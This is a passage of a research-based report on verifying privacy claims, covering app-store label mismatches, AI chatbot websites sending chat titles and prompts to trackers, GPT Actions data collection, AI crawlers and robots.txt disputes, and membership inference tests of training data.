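Missing traffic also makes it harder to tell contrary labels from inadequate ones. If a developer declares two purposes and the test triggers only one, the other looks like a false declaration, so a label that is merely incomplete can count as contrary. The total is therefore more reliable than the split between these two categories.

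### Honest error and deceit

Many of these developers may not have known that their labels were wrong. In games, 97% of the omitted data went to third parties, often through their libraries. Xiao and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 most popular libraries in their dataset came with guidance on filling in Apple's label. The guidance was incomplete for three libraries, incorrect for seven and vague for one.

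Flurry, an analytics library, collected precise location by default in 76 of the apps with mismatches, but its guide for developers had no instruction to declare location. A developer who trusted the guide and kept the default would have published a false label in good faith.

Developers' ignorance is a weaker explanation in other cases. An app for members of a trade union sent social security numbers and employee IDs to OneSignal, a notification company. OneSignal gets such data only if the developer writes code to send it, so the developer must have known about the transfer, but may still have misunderstood the privacy label form. Appy Pie, which builds apps for other businesses, distributed 15 apps with mismatches, all labeled "Data Not Collected". At least one sent the user's precise location to a server that Appy Pie owns.

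In 347 apps, developers gave "App Functionality" as the purpose for data that was used for advertising. Some may have deliberately chosen the more acceptable reason, while others may have thought that ads help the app function by paying for it. Network traffic can't show which explanation is right. To find out, an investigator would need to know who wrote the code, whether the developer could have turned the collection off, and what the developer did after learning about it.

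This distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but less for whether a label is legally deceptive. The FTC's test does not depend on whether the company meant to mislead anyone, so an honest mistake can still be a deceptive practice.

### Comparing labels with privacy policies

Comparing a label with the same developer's privacy policy takes much less work than running the app. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made this comparison for 40 popular Android apps and reported discrepancies in nearly 80% of them.

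Khatun and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 6,051 apps collected in August and September 2025. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, to extract from each policy which of Google's 14 data categories the developer collects and which it shares, then checked each answer against the label. The policy and label disagreed in 33.1% of cases for collection and 31.1% for sharing.

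Agreement in two thirds of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because both documents leave many categories out and so often agree by chance. The researchers corrected for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. Solving the equation for *P*ₑ shows that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on sharing, compared with the 69% observed.

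In most disagreements, the policy covered more than the label. For sharing, 26% of all comparisons involved a category that appeared in the policy but not on the label, and 5% involved the reverse. This is consistent with developers underreporting on labels but doesn't prove it, because a policy may cover a company's website and several products, while a label covers one app. For example, the model extracted passport numbers and payment information from the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and neither is on the app's label. Without testing the app, nobody can tell whether the label is incomplete or the policy describes data that the app never collects. Google's exemption for service providers also means that a policy and a label can disagree about sharing while both are correct.

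The method itself creates some of the mismatches. When developers wrote only that they "may share your information", the researchers treated everything the developer collects as shared, which affected 1,315 apps. To estimate the effect, the researchers reduced the sharing figures in proportion to the number of affected apps, which lowered the 26% to 20.4%. That calculation assumes that those apps had an average number of mismatches, but the rule probably gave them more, so the true effect could be larger.

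More than 90% of apps had at least one category that appeared in the policy but not on the label. This is weak evidence that the labels are wrong, because the model could misread any of the 14 categories for each app. If it misread one category in 20, and its errors were independent, about half of all apps would show a false mismatch (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

ChatGPT's Android app shows how little a user can learn from a privacy label that follows the rules. In late 2025, OpenAI declared on the label that the app may share only device or other IDs with third parties, but in its privacy policy it described giving a wider range of data to service providers, including analytics companies. Khatun and colleagues conclude that OpenAI was operating within Google's rules. As an example of the data analytics companies can hold, they cite a November 2025 breach at Mixpanel that exposed names, email addresses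 and approximate locations. Those data came from OpenAI's website for software developers, and the breach did not affect ChatGPT users, so it is not evidence that the app's label was wrong.

### Whether store rules changed children's apps

Besides the label, Google influences developers through its rules for children's apps. These apps may not collect the Android advertising ID, and any advertising libraries they use must come from an approved list. Alomar and colleagues tested 7,377 children's apps in 2023 and compared the results with those of the 2018 children's app study, whose interception method PoliCheck later used.

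The share of apps that sent an advertising ID fell from 59% to 8.8%, or to 11.2% counting apps that stopped during the 2023 tests. The share that sent location coordinates fell from 3% to 0.1%. More developers also used the settings that libraries provide for children's apps. The share of apps using Unity's advertising library that correctly identified their users to Unity as children rose from 16.5% in 2018 to 61% by 2023.

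Alomar and colleagues think Google's rules are the likely cause. The fall is so large that some real improvement almost certainly occurred, but the study can't isolate the cause. The 2018 sample included only apps enrolled in Google's program for families, while the 2023 sample was broader. The FTC also brought children's privacy cases between the two samples, and the researchers had no comparison group of apps for adults.

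Despite this improvement, many apps had missing or inaccurate labels. Of the 828 apps that sent personal data such as advertising IDs or location, 284 had no label and 207 had an inaccurate one. In 109 of the inaccurate labels, the developer declared that the app neither collected nor shared any data.

Between the two rounds of testing in 2023, the number of apps without a label dropped from 2,189 to 499, while Google was warning developers about incomplete labels. The drop is weak evidence of successful enforcement, because only 177 of the apps that had lacked a label published one. Most of the others were not tested again, often because they were no longer available or would not install.

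After the first round, developers added the missing disclosures to the labels of 57 apps, but removed device identifiers from the labels of 41 others that still sent them. Five developers who had wrongly claimed to encrypt data corrected the label instead of encrypting the data, which made the label more accurate without making users safer.

The researchers also surveyed 53 developers of children's apps, out of 2,378 invited, so the answers may not be typical. Of those who replied, 60% did not use traffic analysis tools before submitting their labels. One said of filling in the form, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random", and then waited to see whether Google objected. *Developers Say the Darnedest Things* (Alomar and Egelman, 2022) had already found developers who assumed their apps were compliant as long as no store had rejected them. If a store rarely checks labels,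 developers can mistake the lack of an objection for approval.

### What a standard form gains and loses

A standard form makes apps easier to compare. Researchers can count the weather apps that declare they collect precise location, for example, without having to interpret hundreds of privacy policies. They can also compare what the same app declares in each store. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores, which found that 60% declared different practices on iOS and Android. Some of these mismatches may reflect differences between the two forms or between the two versions of an app, but they still help investigators decide which apps to examine first.

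Labels are also easier to prove wrong than privacy policies. Developers must declare everything they collect, so leaving an item off the label amounts to denying that they collect it, while leaving it out of a privacy policy would only be an omission. "Data Not Collected" is an especially clear commitment, because a single recorded transmission of data that the developer keeps can contradict it.

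The labels lack detail. Neither form requires developers to name the companies that receive data, so the emoji keyboard that sent phone numbers to Avazu could have had an accurate label that didn't mention Avazu. Developers also can't explain on the form that they collect some data only in certain circumstances. Khatun and colleagues cite research showing that labels answer only a minority of users' privacy questions and leave out who receives the data.

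The strongest argument against labels is that a wrong one can do more harm than none. Someone who chooses an app because of a false "Data Not Collected" label would have been more careful without it. But the form makes developers commit to specific answers, which outsiders can test even if the developer guessed. This only helps if someone runs the tests. Lalaine took about three minutes per app, and could test about 600 apps a day on four iPhones. Apple and Google could run similar tests before publishing an app and show the developer any mismatches. These tests would still miss data that the app sends only after login, but they would catch many of the mistakes caused by libraries.

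## AI chatbots whose web traffic was compared with their privacy policies

Many AI chatbot websites load scripts from advertising and analytics companies, as shops and news sites do. The scripts run in the user's browser, so researchers can record what they send using much the same methods as for Android apps. The data can be more sensitive, because the page contains the user's questions, the chatbot's answers and often the user's name.

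### One prompt on 20 chatbots

In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Wang and colleagues tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini. They created a new account on each site and typed "pregnancy test near me", which combines a health matter with an implied location. They used Chrome because it lacked the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox. In each session they recorded everything the browser sent, from loading the site until the chatbot finished its answer. Seven of the chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, and the researchers repeated the test in that mode.

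Scripts often compress or encode data before sending it, so the researchers first reversed the common encodings. They then searched the traffic for chat content (the prompt, words from it, the answer, and the chat's title and web address) and for details that could identify the user (name, email address, account identifiers and cookies).

They also searched for hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short code from which the text is hard to recover. But the same email address always produces the same code, so the researchers could hash their test address by each common method and look for the results. Advertisers can also use matching hashes, because a company that receives the same hash from two websites can tell that the same person used both.

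The researchers counted a recipient as a third party only if a different company owned it, so ChatGPT's traffic to openai.com and Gemini's traffic to Google Analytics did not count.

### What other companies received

On 17 of the 20 sites, the browser sent information to at least one third party. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai. Google and Meta run large advertising businesses of their own, so the lack of third parties on their chatbots' sites is weak evidence that advertisers don't benefit from the data.

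Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service. Website operators use session replay to watch how visitors move around a page, and its script copies the page's contents, which on a chatbot's site include the conversation. Clarity received the full prompt, parts of the answer, and the user's name and email address from all three sites. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, also uses Clarity, but there the researchers found only message identifiers and the order of the messages.

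Fifteen chatbots shared the chat's web address or its identifier. This figure appears to include Gemini, which sent identifiers to Google's own analytics service, so the number that sent them to another company may be 14. The address usually contains none of the conversation, but it can give access to it. IMDEA Networks, a research institute that examined ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, warns in its statement *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that in some cases anyone with the link could open the chat. The institute named Grok and Perplexity as services that had sent such links to trackers, and called its findings preliminary. Even when a chat requires a login, the recipient can use the identifier to tell that several events belong to the same conversation.

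Some sites sent users' identities through tools unrelated to advertising. Claude and Mistral use a customer-support widget from Intercom. Even if the user never opened the widget, it sent Intercom their email address, name and internal user ID when the chat page loaded. Character.AI sent email addresses to Sentry, which helps developers find errors in their software, and also configured Sentry's script to record users' IP addresses. Jazlan and colleagues considered neither necessary for ordinary error monitoring.

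Five of the seven chatbots tested in private mode still contacted third parties, but Jazlan and colleagues found no content or identity in what they sent. This is encouraging, but the test was small. Even if the seven sessions were a random sample, the rate of leaks could be as high as about 35% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/7)). The test also left out the worst cases, the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity, because none of them offered a private mode. The researchers started recording only when they opened the private session, but someone who loads Claude's normal chat page before switching to private mode may already have sent Intercom their email address.

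### How a page title gives away a conversation

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, a conference paper released in October 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) tested 42 services, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialized in education, health or law. They ran longer sessions between 6 and 20 May 2026. On the general chatbots, they created an account, asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then switched back and forth between the two chats.

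They found that 21 services sent the chat's title to trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompt. Both totals count iAsk's companion mode as a separate service, but their list of 42 services includes iAsk only once, so the totals for distinct services are 20 and eight. The companion mode, which offers emotional support, sent trackers a prompt in which the user described feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

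Many chatbots generate a short title for each chat so that users can find it later. The title reaches trackers in four steps:

1. The user asks for a dentist in a particular neighborhood, and the chatbot generates a title that summarizes the question.
2. The website makes this the title of the page, which the browser displays on the tab.
3. The user switches to another chat and back. The website treats each chat as a separate page, so the analytics script registers a new page view.
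4. The script reads the page title, as it does on every site, and sends it to the analytics company.

The page title that the script sends from a chatbot's site summarizes what the user asked. On a shop's website, the same script might send "Men's Running Shoes", so its developers could reasonably treat a title as harmless information about a page.

Bekos and colleagues used VisibleV8, a modified Chromium browser that logs the calls scripts make to the browser, to identify which scripts were responsible. If a script read the title and then sent a request containing it, they treated the two events as connected. They tested nine of the general chatbots that had leaked titles, repeating the process for five actions: submitting a prompt, switching chats, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking an unrelated button.

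| What the script reads | What it finds on a chatbot's site | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The page title | A summary of the user's question | Meta's tracking script on Genspark |
| The page address | On You.com, the entire prompt | Google Ads on You.com |
| Text and form fields on the page | The prompt, even before the chat has a title | Microsoft Clarity on Writesonic |
| The item the user clicks | The title of an earlier chat in the sidebar | The analytics service Amplitude on Manus |

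All nine sites sent the chat's title to a third party when the user switched chats. Only six sent the title or the prompt when the user submitted it, partly because some scripts ran before the title existed.

Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address, sometimes as a hash, to a tracker. For eight of them, the same company received both the email address and the conversation data. For six of those eight, the two arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier, so the company could connect them directly. AI Lawyer, one of the specialized services, sent the title of a legal chat and the user's email address in a single request to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

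### Why the two studies' counts differ

The two counts (17 of 20 chatbots and 21 of 42) measure different things. Jazlan and colleagues counted chatbots that sent any information to a third party, while Bekos and colleagues counted those that sent titles or prompts to advertising, analytics or tracking companies. A chatbot that shared only a chat address, without any text from the conversation, would be included in the first count but not the second.

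The two studies had 19 chatbots in common. Bekos and colleagues found title leaks on nine of these, while Jazlan and colleagues reported that only four sent prompts or keywords to third parties through page titles. Three chatbots appear in both groups. Longer sessions explain part of the difference. In the instrumented tests, ChatOn leaked its title only when the user switched chats, and Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording after the first answer. On Character.AI and PolyBuzz, the title is the name of the character the user is talking to, so a search for words from the prompt would miss it.

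The results for prompts conflict more sharply. None of the three chatbots that sent conversation text to Clarity in the first study is among the nine services that sent prompts in the second. The sites may have changed their settings between the tests, and the search methods may also have mattered. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for plain and URL-encoded text in their instrumented sessions, a search that would miss prompts in compressed files.

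Claude is in the group of four but not in the group of nine. Jazlan and colleagues found that Intercom's widget on Claude had collected a page title containing a word from the prompt. Bekos and colleagues searched for the whole title and reported no such leak on Claude. So neither study gives a complete list, and a chatbot's absence from one list is not good evidence that it kept conversations from third parties.

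Both studies also tested each site only a few times. Bekos and colleagues ran one session per configuration, from the eastern United States, and accepted all tracking when a site asked for consent. Their results do not show what happens when a user refuses tracking, or what a European user's browser would send.

### Comparing the traffic with the policies

All 20 privacy policies in the first study disclosed that the company may use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but eight described only categories of recipients or purposes of sharing. The policies for ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some third parties but left out Clarity, which had received the text of the conversation. The policies for Claude and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, listed a broad set of the third parties on those sites and described the kinds of data involved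 in each type of sharing.

The five disclosure types from the Android study describe these differences more precisely. One data flow on Genspark is conversation text going to Microsoft. Jazlan and colleagues report no statement in Genspark's policy that covers this flow, so "omitted" is the best provisional classification. If the policy contained a broad statement that analytics providers may receive what users type, the disclosure would be "vague" instead.

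A partial list of recipients can be more misleading than none, because a reader may take it to be complete. PoliCheck, the tool from the Android study, would give the same result if Genspark had named nobody. The FTC's test for deception could account for the difference, because it also covers misleading omissions.

For Claude, the result depends on the data flow. The disclosure that email addresses go to Intercom is clear if Anthropic's list says that Intercom receives contact details. It is harder to disclose clearly that Intercom receives words from prompts, because the policy would have to explain that a page title can contain part of a conversation. According to IMDEA Networks, the policies of all four services it examined, including Claude, acknowledge trackers and sharing with business partners but never clearly state that the shared data includes conversations. This suggests that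 the disclosure is vague at best. Users may therefore know which companies receive their data without knowing that it includes parts of their conversations.

Bekos and colleagues found a similar problem in the policies of the services that had leaked titles or prompts. Many of these services disclosed that they collected page views, clicks and session lengths. This is technically accurate, since a page view normally includes the page's title, but few users would expect it to include a summary of their medical question.

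Several companies also stated that they do not sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising scripts on their sites were collecting information about conversations. PoliCheck ignores the purpose of data sharing, so it could classify these statements as incorrect disclosures. The traffic proves only that an advertising company received the data, which it may have used just to count visitors.

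The result of a comparison also depends on the date of the policy. According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on 30 April 2026 to disclose that it shares user information with marketing partners to target advertising. A data flow covered by the new version could have been classed as an omission in early April and as a vague disclosure in May, even if ChatGPT's website had not changed. Jazlan and colleagues cite archived copies of the policies they read, so others can repeat the comparison using the same text.

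### What the companies changed

ChatGPT and Grok were sending chat titles to trackers when Bekos and colleagues first tested them. Both developers removed the trackers before the researchers began testing with the instrumented browser, and the researchers do not establish why. Users filed two class actions against OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that its trackers had sent information about conversations to third parties, so the company may have had legal reasons to act. Perplexity has faced a similar lawsuit since March.

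The researchers notified the other services that had leaked titles or prompts. TheLawGPT changed the settings of the tracker responsible. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the report to the relevant teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving it, but none of these six had a confirmed fix.

Companies can fix most of the leaks with simple technical changes, without giving up analytics or advertising. A company can give each chat page a neutral title, remove chat identifiers from the addresses it reports to trackers, and set its session-replay tool to mask conversations and account details. It can also withhold prompts from services that do not need them. For example, Genspark sent Google Maps the full prompt to display a map, when coordinates would have been enough.

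### Browser assistants and GPT Actions

An AI assistant installed as a browser extension can read other websites, while a chatbot's own website can pass on only what the user tells the chatbot. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) used software to intercept traffic between a laptop and the internet, opened public pages and private accounts, and asked each assistant to summarize what was on the screen. The final version of the study covers nine assistants. Vekaria and colleagues found that the assistants often sent the full content of a page to their own developers' servers, and that some also shared prompts and identifiers with trackers such as Google Analytics.

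One of the assistants, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms. In the tests, it sent medical records from a university health portal and a social security number entered on a US tax authority page. An earlier version of Vekaria and colleagues' paper lists the types of data each extension declared. Merlin's entry included personally identifiable information and location but not website content. If the entry was complete, Merlin's declaration left out a type of data it collected, like an incomplete app-store privacy label.

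Two other studies looked at GPT Actions. OpenAI lets anyone build a customized version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, and an Action sends data from it to an outside service such as a calendar or a shop. The developer writes a specification describing each piece of data the Action needs, and the model takes that data from the conversation. In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) downloaded 4,592 of these specifications in May 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the requested data into 145 types.

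A language model then compared each data type with the Action's privacy policy, using the five disclosure types. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed their data collection, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of the data types they requested. The researchers resolved contradictions in the developer's favor. If one sentence vaguely admitted collecting data and another denied it, they classified the disclosure as vague, whereas PoliCheck would have classified it as incorrect or ambiguous.

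Some Actions requested data that they had no obvious need for. In a GPT that suggests healthy recipes, one Action looked up recipes and requested only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. A second Action, from an advertising company, requested the user's whole question, including details about their health. Wu and colleagues also found that 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions requested passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of these requests were for access keys, and 0.7% of the GPTs requested passwords.

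*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 GPTs with a similar method. About 35% of the 44,102 data fields in the GPTs' specifications could carry personal or sensitive information, and 15% of the corresponding policies disclosed all of it. This is higher than Wu and colleagues' 5.8% partly because Carrillo and colleagues looked only for personal information, while Wu and colleagues also expected policies to cover other data, such as search queries and app settings.

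Both results come from specifications, not recorded traffic. A particular user may never trigger the data collection that a specification describes, just as they may never trigger the collection written into an Android app's code. Both datasets date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe the services that people now connect to chatbots.

### What happens on the company's servers

The traffic tests in all these studies show what leaves the browser, but not what happens to the data afterwards. A chatbot company usually has to receive a question to answer it, so the transmission itself breaks no promise. The tests don't show how long the company stores the conversation, which employees can read it, or whether the company trains a model on it. These are among the practices that worry researchers most. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot companies' policies,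 identifies risks from keeping data indefinitely and from using sensitive personal information to build models.

A company can also pass data to third parties from its own servers, which a browser test cannot detect. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send requests to its own website containing fields associated with two outside analytics services, Datadog and Statsig. They counted these requests as first-party traffic. The browser would have sent the same requests whether OpenAI kept the data or forwarded it.

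Researchers can sometimes use a model's answers to infer what a server has stored. Vekaria and colleagues told browser assistants facts about a fictional user, such as his age and interests, and then asked about them in a new tab. If an assistant answers correctly more often than chance, the information has been kept somewhere. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence of deletion, because the company may have stored the data without giving the model access to it. The researchers deleted the chat history between tests but could not confirm that the companies had also deleted it from their servers.

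The encouraging result for private chats has the same limit. If OpenAI kept a temporary chat for years or trained a model on it, the user's browser would still have sent the same data. Checking OpenAI's promises to delete Temporary Chats and not train on them would require access to the company's records or, for some cloud services, signed proof of which software the servers run.

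## Promises about what AI models are trained on

AI companies gather much of their training text with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch web pages and follow the links on them. OpenAI tells website owners in its developer documentation that blocking its crawler, GPTBot, signals that the company should not train its foundation models on their content. Outsiders can't tell from a browser's traffic whether the company acts on that signal. They have instead relied on website logs of crawler visits, the finished models' answers, and documents that companies had to hand over in court.

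### How a website recognises a crawler

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, defines the format. One line names a crawler, and the lines below it list the paths that crawler should avoid. "Disallow: /" covers the whole site, and an asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler not named in the file. Crawlers may use a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a visit an hour after an owner adds a rule is not a violation.

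The standard describes these rules as "not a form of access authorization". A crawler that ignores them still gets the page unless the site also blocks it by technical means. Ignoring the rules therefore breaks a commitment only if the company promised to follow them, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have for at least some of their crawlers.

With each request, a crawler sends a line of text called the user agent, which contains the crawler's name. Anyone can write anything there, so some companies also publish the internet addresses their crawlers use. A site owner needs both the user agent and the address to know who visited.

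| What the log contains | What it supports |
|---|---|
| GPTBot's name and an address on OpenAI's list | OpenAI's crawler visited |
| GPTBot's name and an address not on the list | Probably someone else using GPTBot's name |
| The name of an ordinary browser and an unlisted address | A person, or a crawler in disguise; the log alone can't settle which |

Even a complete server log can't show how a company uses a page after fetching it. OpenAI has a separate crawler for search, OAI-SearchBot, which a site can allow while disallowing GPTBot. OpenAI then has a copy of the page, and the site's log would look the same whether or not the company trained on it. Google's opt-out, Google-Extended, is even harder to check because it is only a name that site owners can list in robots.txt. Google fetches the pages with its ordinary crawlers whether or not the owner disallows Google-Extended.

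### Cloudflare's decoy sites

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, accused the AI answer engine Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could describe pages from which they had blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, tested the complaint with decoys:

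1. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could easily discover.
2. They disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and set a firewall to block the two crawlers that Perplexity declares.
3. They asked Perplexity questions about the domains.

Perplexity answered with details from the decoy pages. This is better evidence than an answer about a newspaper article, which other sites may quote, because the decoy text exists in only one place.

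According to Cloudflare, the disguised requests were labeled as coming from the Chrome browser on a Mac, and their IP addresses were not on Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare counted 3–6 million of these requests a day across its network, compared with 20–25 million from the declared crawler. When Cloudflare also blocked the disguised requests, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which suggests that those requests had been supplying the details.

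Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that its software fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, and that it neither stores the page's content nor trains on it. It said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. Dataconomy reported that a Perplexity spokesperson also said Cloudflare's screenshots "show that no content was accessed".

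The BrowserBase explanation could well be right about the millions of requests. Cloudflare identified them using machine learning and network signals, but didn't publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the analysis. But misattributed traffic doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe a decoy site. If Perplexity hired BrowserBase to fetch the page, Perplexity was still responsible for the visit. The two companies contradict each other on whether Perplexity obtained any content, and the decoys' raw logs together with the full answers would probably settle the dispute. Neither company is neutral, and Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers.

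It is also unclear which commitment Perplexity would have broken. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User, the agent that fetches pages for users, generally ignores robots.txt because a person asked for the page. Disguising a crawler would be harder to defend, because a company that publishes its crawlers' names and IP addresses invites site owners to rely on them. Cloudflare's test could not check Perplexity's statement that it doesn't train on the pages.

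### Reddit's logs

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Reddit alleges that an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company had put Reddit on a block list. Reddit calls this false and says its audit logs record more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months.

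If Anthropic promised to stay away entirely, one confirmed visit would contradict that promise. Confirming a visit is difficult because the logs belong to Reddit, which is suing Anthropic. *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (Ghaffary, 2025) describes the 100,000 as attempts to access Reddit's data. An attempt that Reddit's servers refused would still count against the block-list statement, but it would not have given Anthropic anything to train on. Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself vigorously.

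No court has yet tested the logs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that a federal judge declined in September 2026 to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court, so a state court will hear them. Rijo also reports that the judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. That could make the case easier for Reddit, which would not need to rely on robots.txt.

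### Which crawlers obey

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and Savage (2024) combined large-scale measurements with a study of 203 professional artists. They found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but these tools had limited effect on crawlers that don't respond to them. Much of the later evidence concerns page fetchers, which are bots that load a single page to answer a user's question.

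In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a web server and used its robots.txt file to bar ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, from one directory. They then told ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server's log showed that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and fetched the page anyway, although OpenAI's documentation said at the time that site owners could use the file to keep it out. Cloudflare got the opposite result when it repeated its decoy test with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read the file and stopped, and no disguised visitor followed. OpenAI may have changed the bot between the two tests, or the bot's behaviour may depend on conditions that neither team varied.

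In December 2025, OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a user starts the visit. Under the new wording, the visit that Cui and colleagues recorded would not be a breach.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licences. According to TollBit, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached addresses the sites had disallowed in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt, including its page fetcher, Claude-User.

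TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator promised, so its figures measure how well robots.txt works rather than how honest the companies are. As PPC Land points out, a low count may only mean that few sites disallow the bot, and only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User. The figures also don't cover crawlers that collect training data.

A website's text can end up in a training set even if every crawler obeys the site's instructions. Many AI developers use an archive of the web published by Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects pages with its own crawler, CCBot. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 domains that blocked GPTBot completely but gave CCBot full access, including the scientific publisher Elsevier's. OpenAI could therefore train on articles from these sites without GPTBot ever visiting them.

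### Asking the model what it has read

A membership inference test tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Language models predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, and they tend to predict text they have seen before more confidently. A simple score for a text *x* of *T* tokens is the average log-probability that the model gives to each one:

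*s*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁).

The tester picks a threshold τ and declares that the model was trained on *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ τ. The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that also score at or above τ. Easy or formulaic texts score high whether or not the model was trained on them, so the tester can't interpret τ without first measuring the false-positive rate on comparable texts known to be outside the training data.

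Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that testers almost never have suitable texts for comparison. To learn how well a model would predict a novel if it had never seen it, someone would have to retrain the model without the novel, which only the developer could do, and at enormous cost. Testers usually substitute texts published after training ended. But newer texts mention newer people, products and events, so the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. The test then measures a text's age instead of its presence in the training data.

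This is a serious problem in practice. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr took eight published collections of "seen" and "unseen" texts and sorted the texts without consulting any model, using clues such as the dates mentioned. Their sorting was more accurate than that of the best membership inference tests.

Cui and colleagues ran a related test on 1,796 sentences from sites that disallow AI crawlers. They gave a model one sentence, asked for the next, and scored the result by how many words it shared, in the same order, with the real next sentence. They counted a sentence as memorised if the result scored at least 0.83 out of 1. Their counts for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Command-R add up to 305, but their text gives 382.

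The researchers chose the threshold using OPT, a Meta model whose training data are public, and none of the sentences OPT had not seen reached 0.83. That check covers only OPT. Because OPT was open, the researchers could control its word choice directly. For the four closed models, they put the real sentence's words in the prompt and told the model to use them. A capable model can often arrange a list of words into the right sentence without having read it, and nobody measured how often these four do.

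Another problem is that, even where a model did memorise a sentence, its developer may have copied the page before the owner had written any rule against it. All 1,796 sentences were published before 10 May 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, and the researchers read the sites' robots.txt files in April 2024.

### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI had trained on 34 technical books that O'Reilly Media had published but not licensed to OpenAI. Most of the text is behind a paywall. The researchers showed the model each paragraph alongside three paraphrases of it and asked it to pick the original. They varied the order of the options because models tend to favour certain positions. A model that had never seen the paragraph and had no other clues would be right 25% of the time.

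They then compared books published before the model's training ended with books published afterwards, using a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% means the older book always scores higher. For the paywalled text, AUROC was 82% for GPT-4o and only slightly above 50% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

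The newer books are the control group, so Zhang and colleagues' objection applies. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to meet it by giving the same test to GPT-4o mini, which has the same training cutoff. They reasoned that if the newer books were written differently, the smaller model should detect the difference too, but it scored about 50%. This is some evidence against the objection, but a small model is also worse at detecting subtle differences in style, so such differences could still explain GPT-4o's score.

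The sample is also small. If the 34 books were split evenly between old and new, a standard approximation gives the 82% a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. That range still excludes 50%, but it makes it hard to interpret the finding that GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text better than the free previews (64%). One would expect the reverse if OpenAI had collected the books from the open web. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, founded the company whose books they tested.

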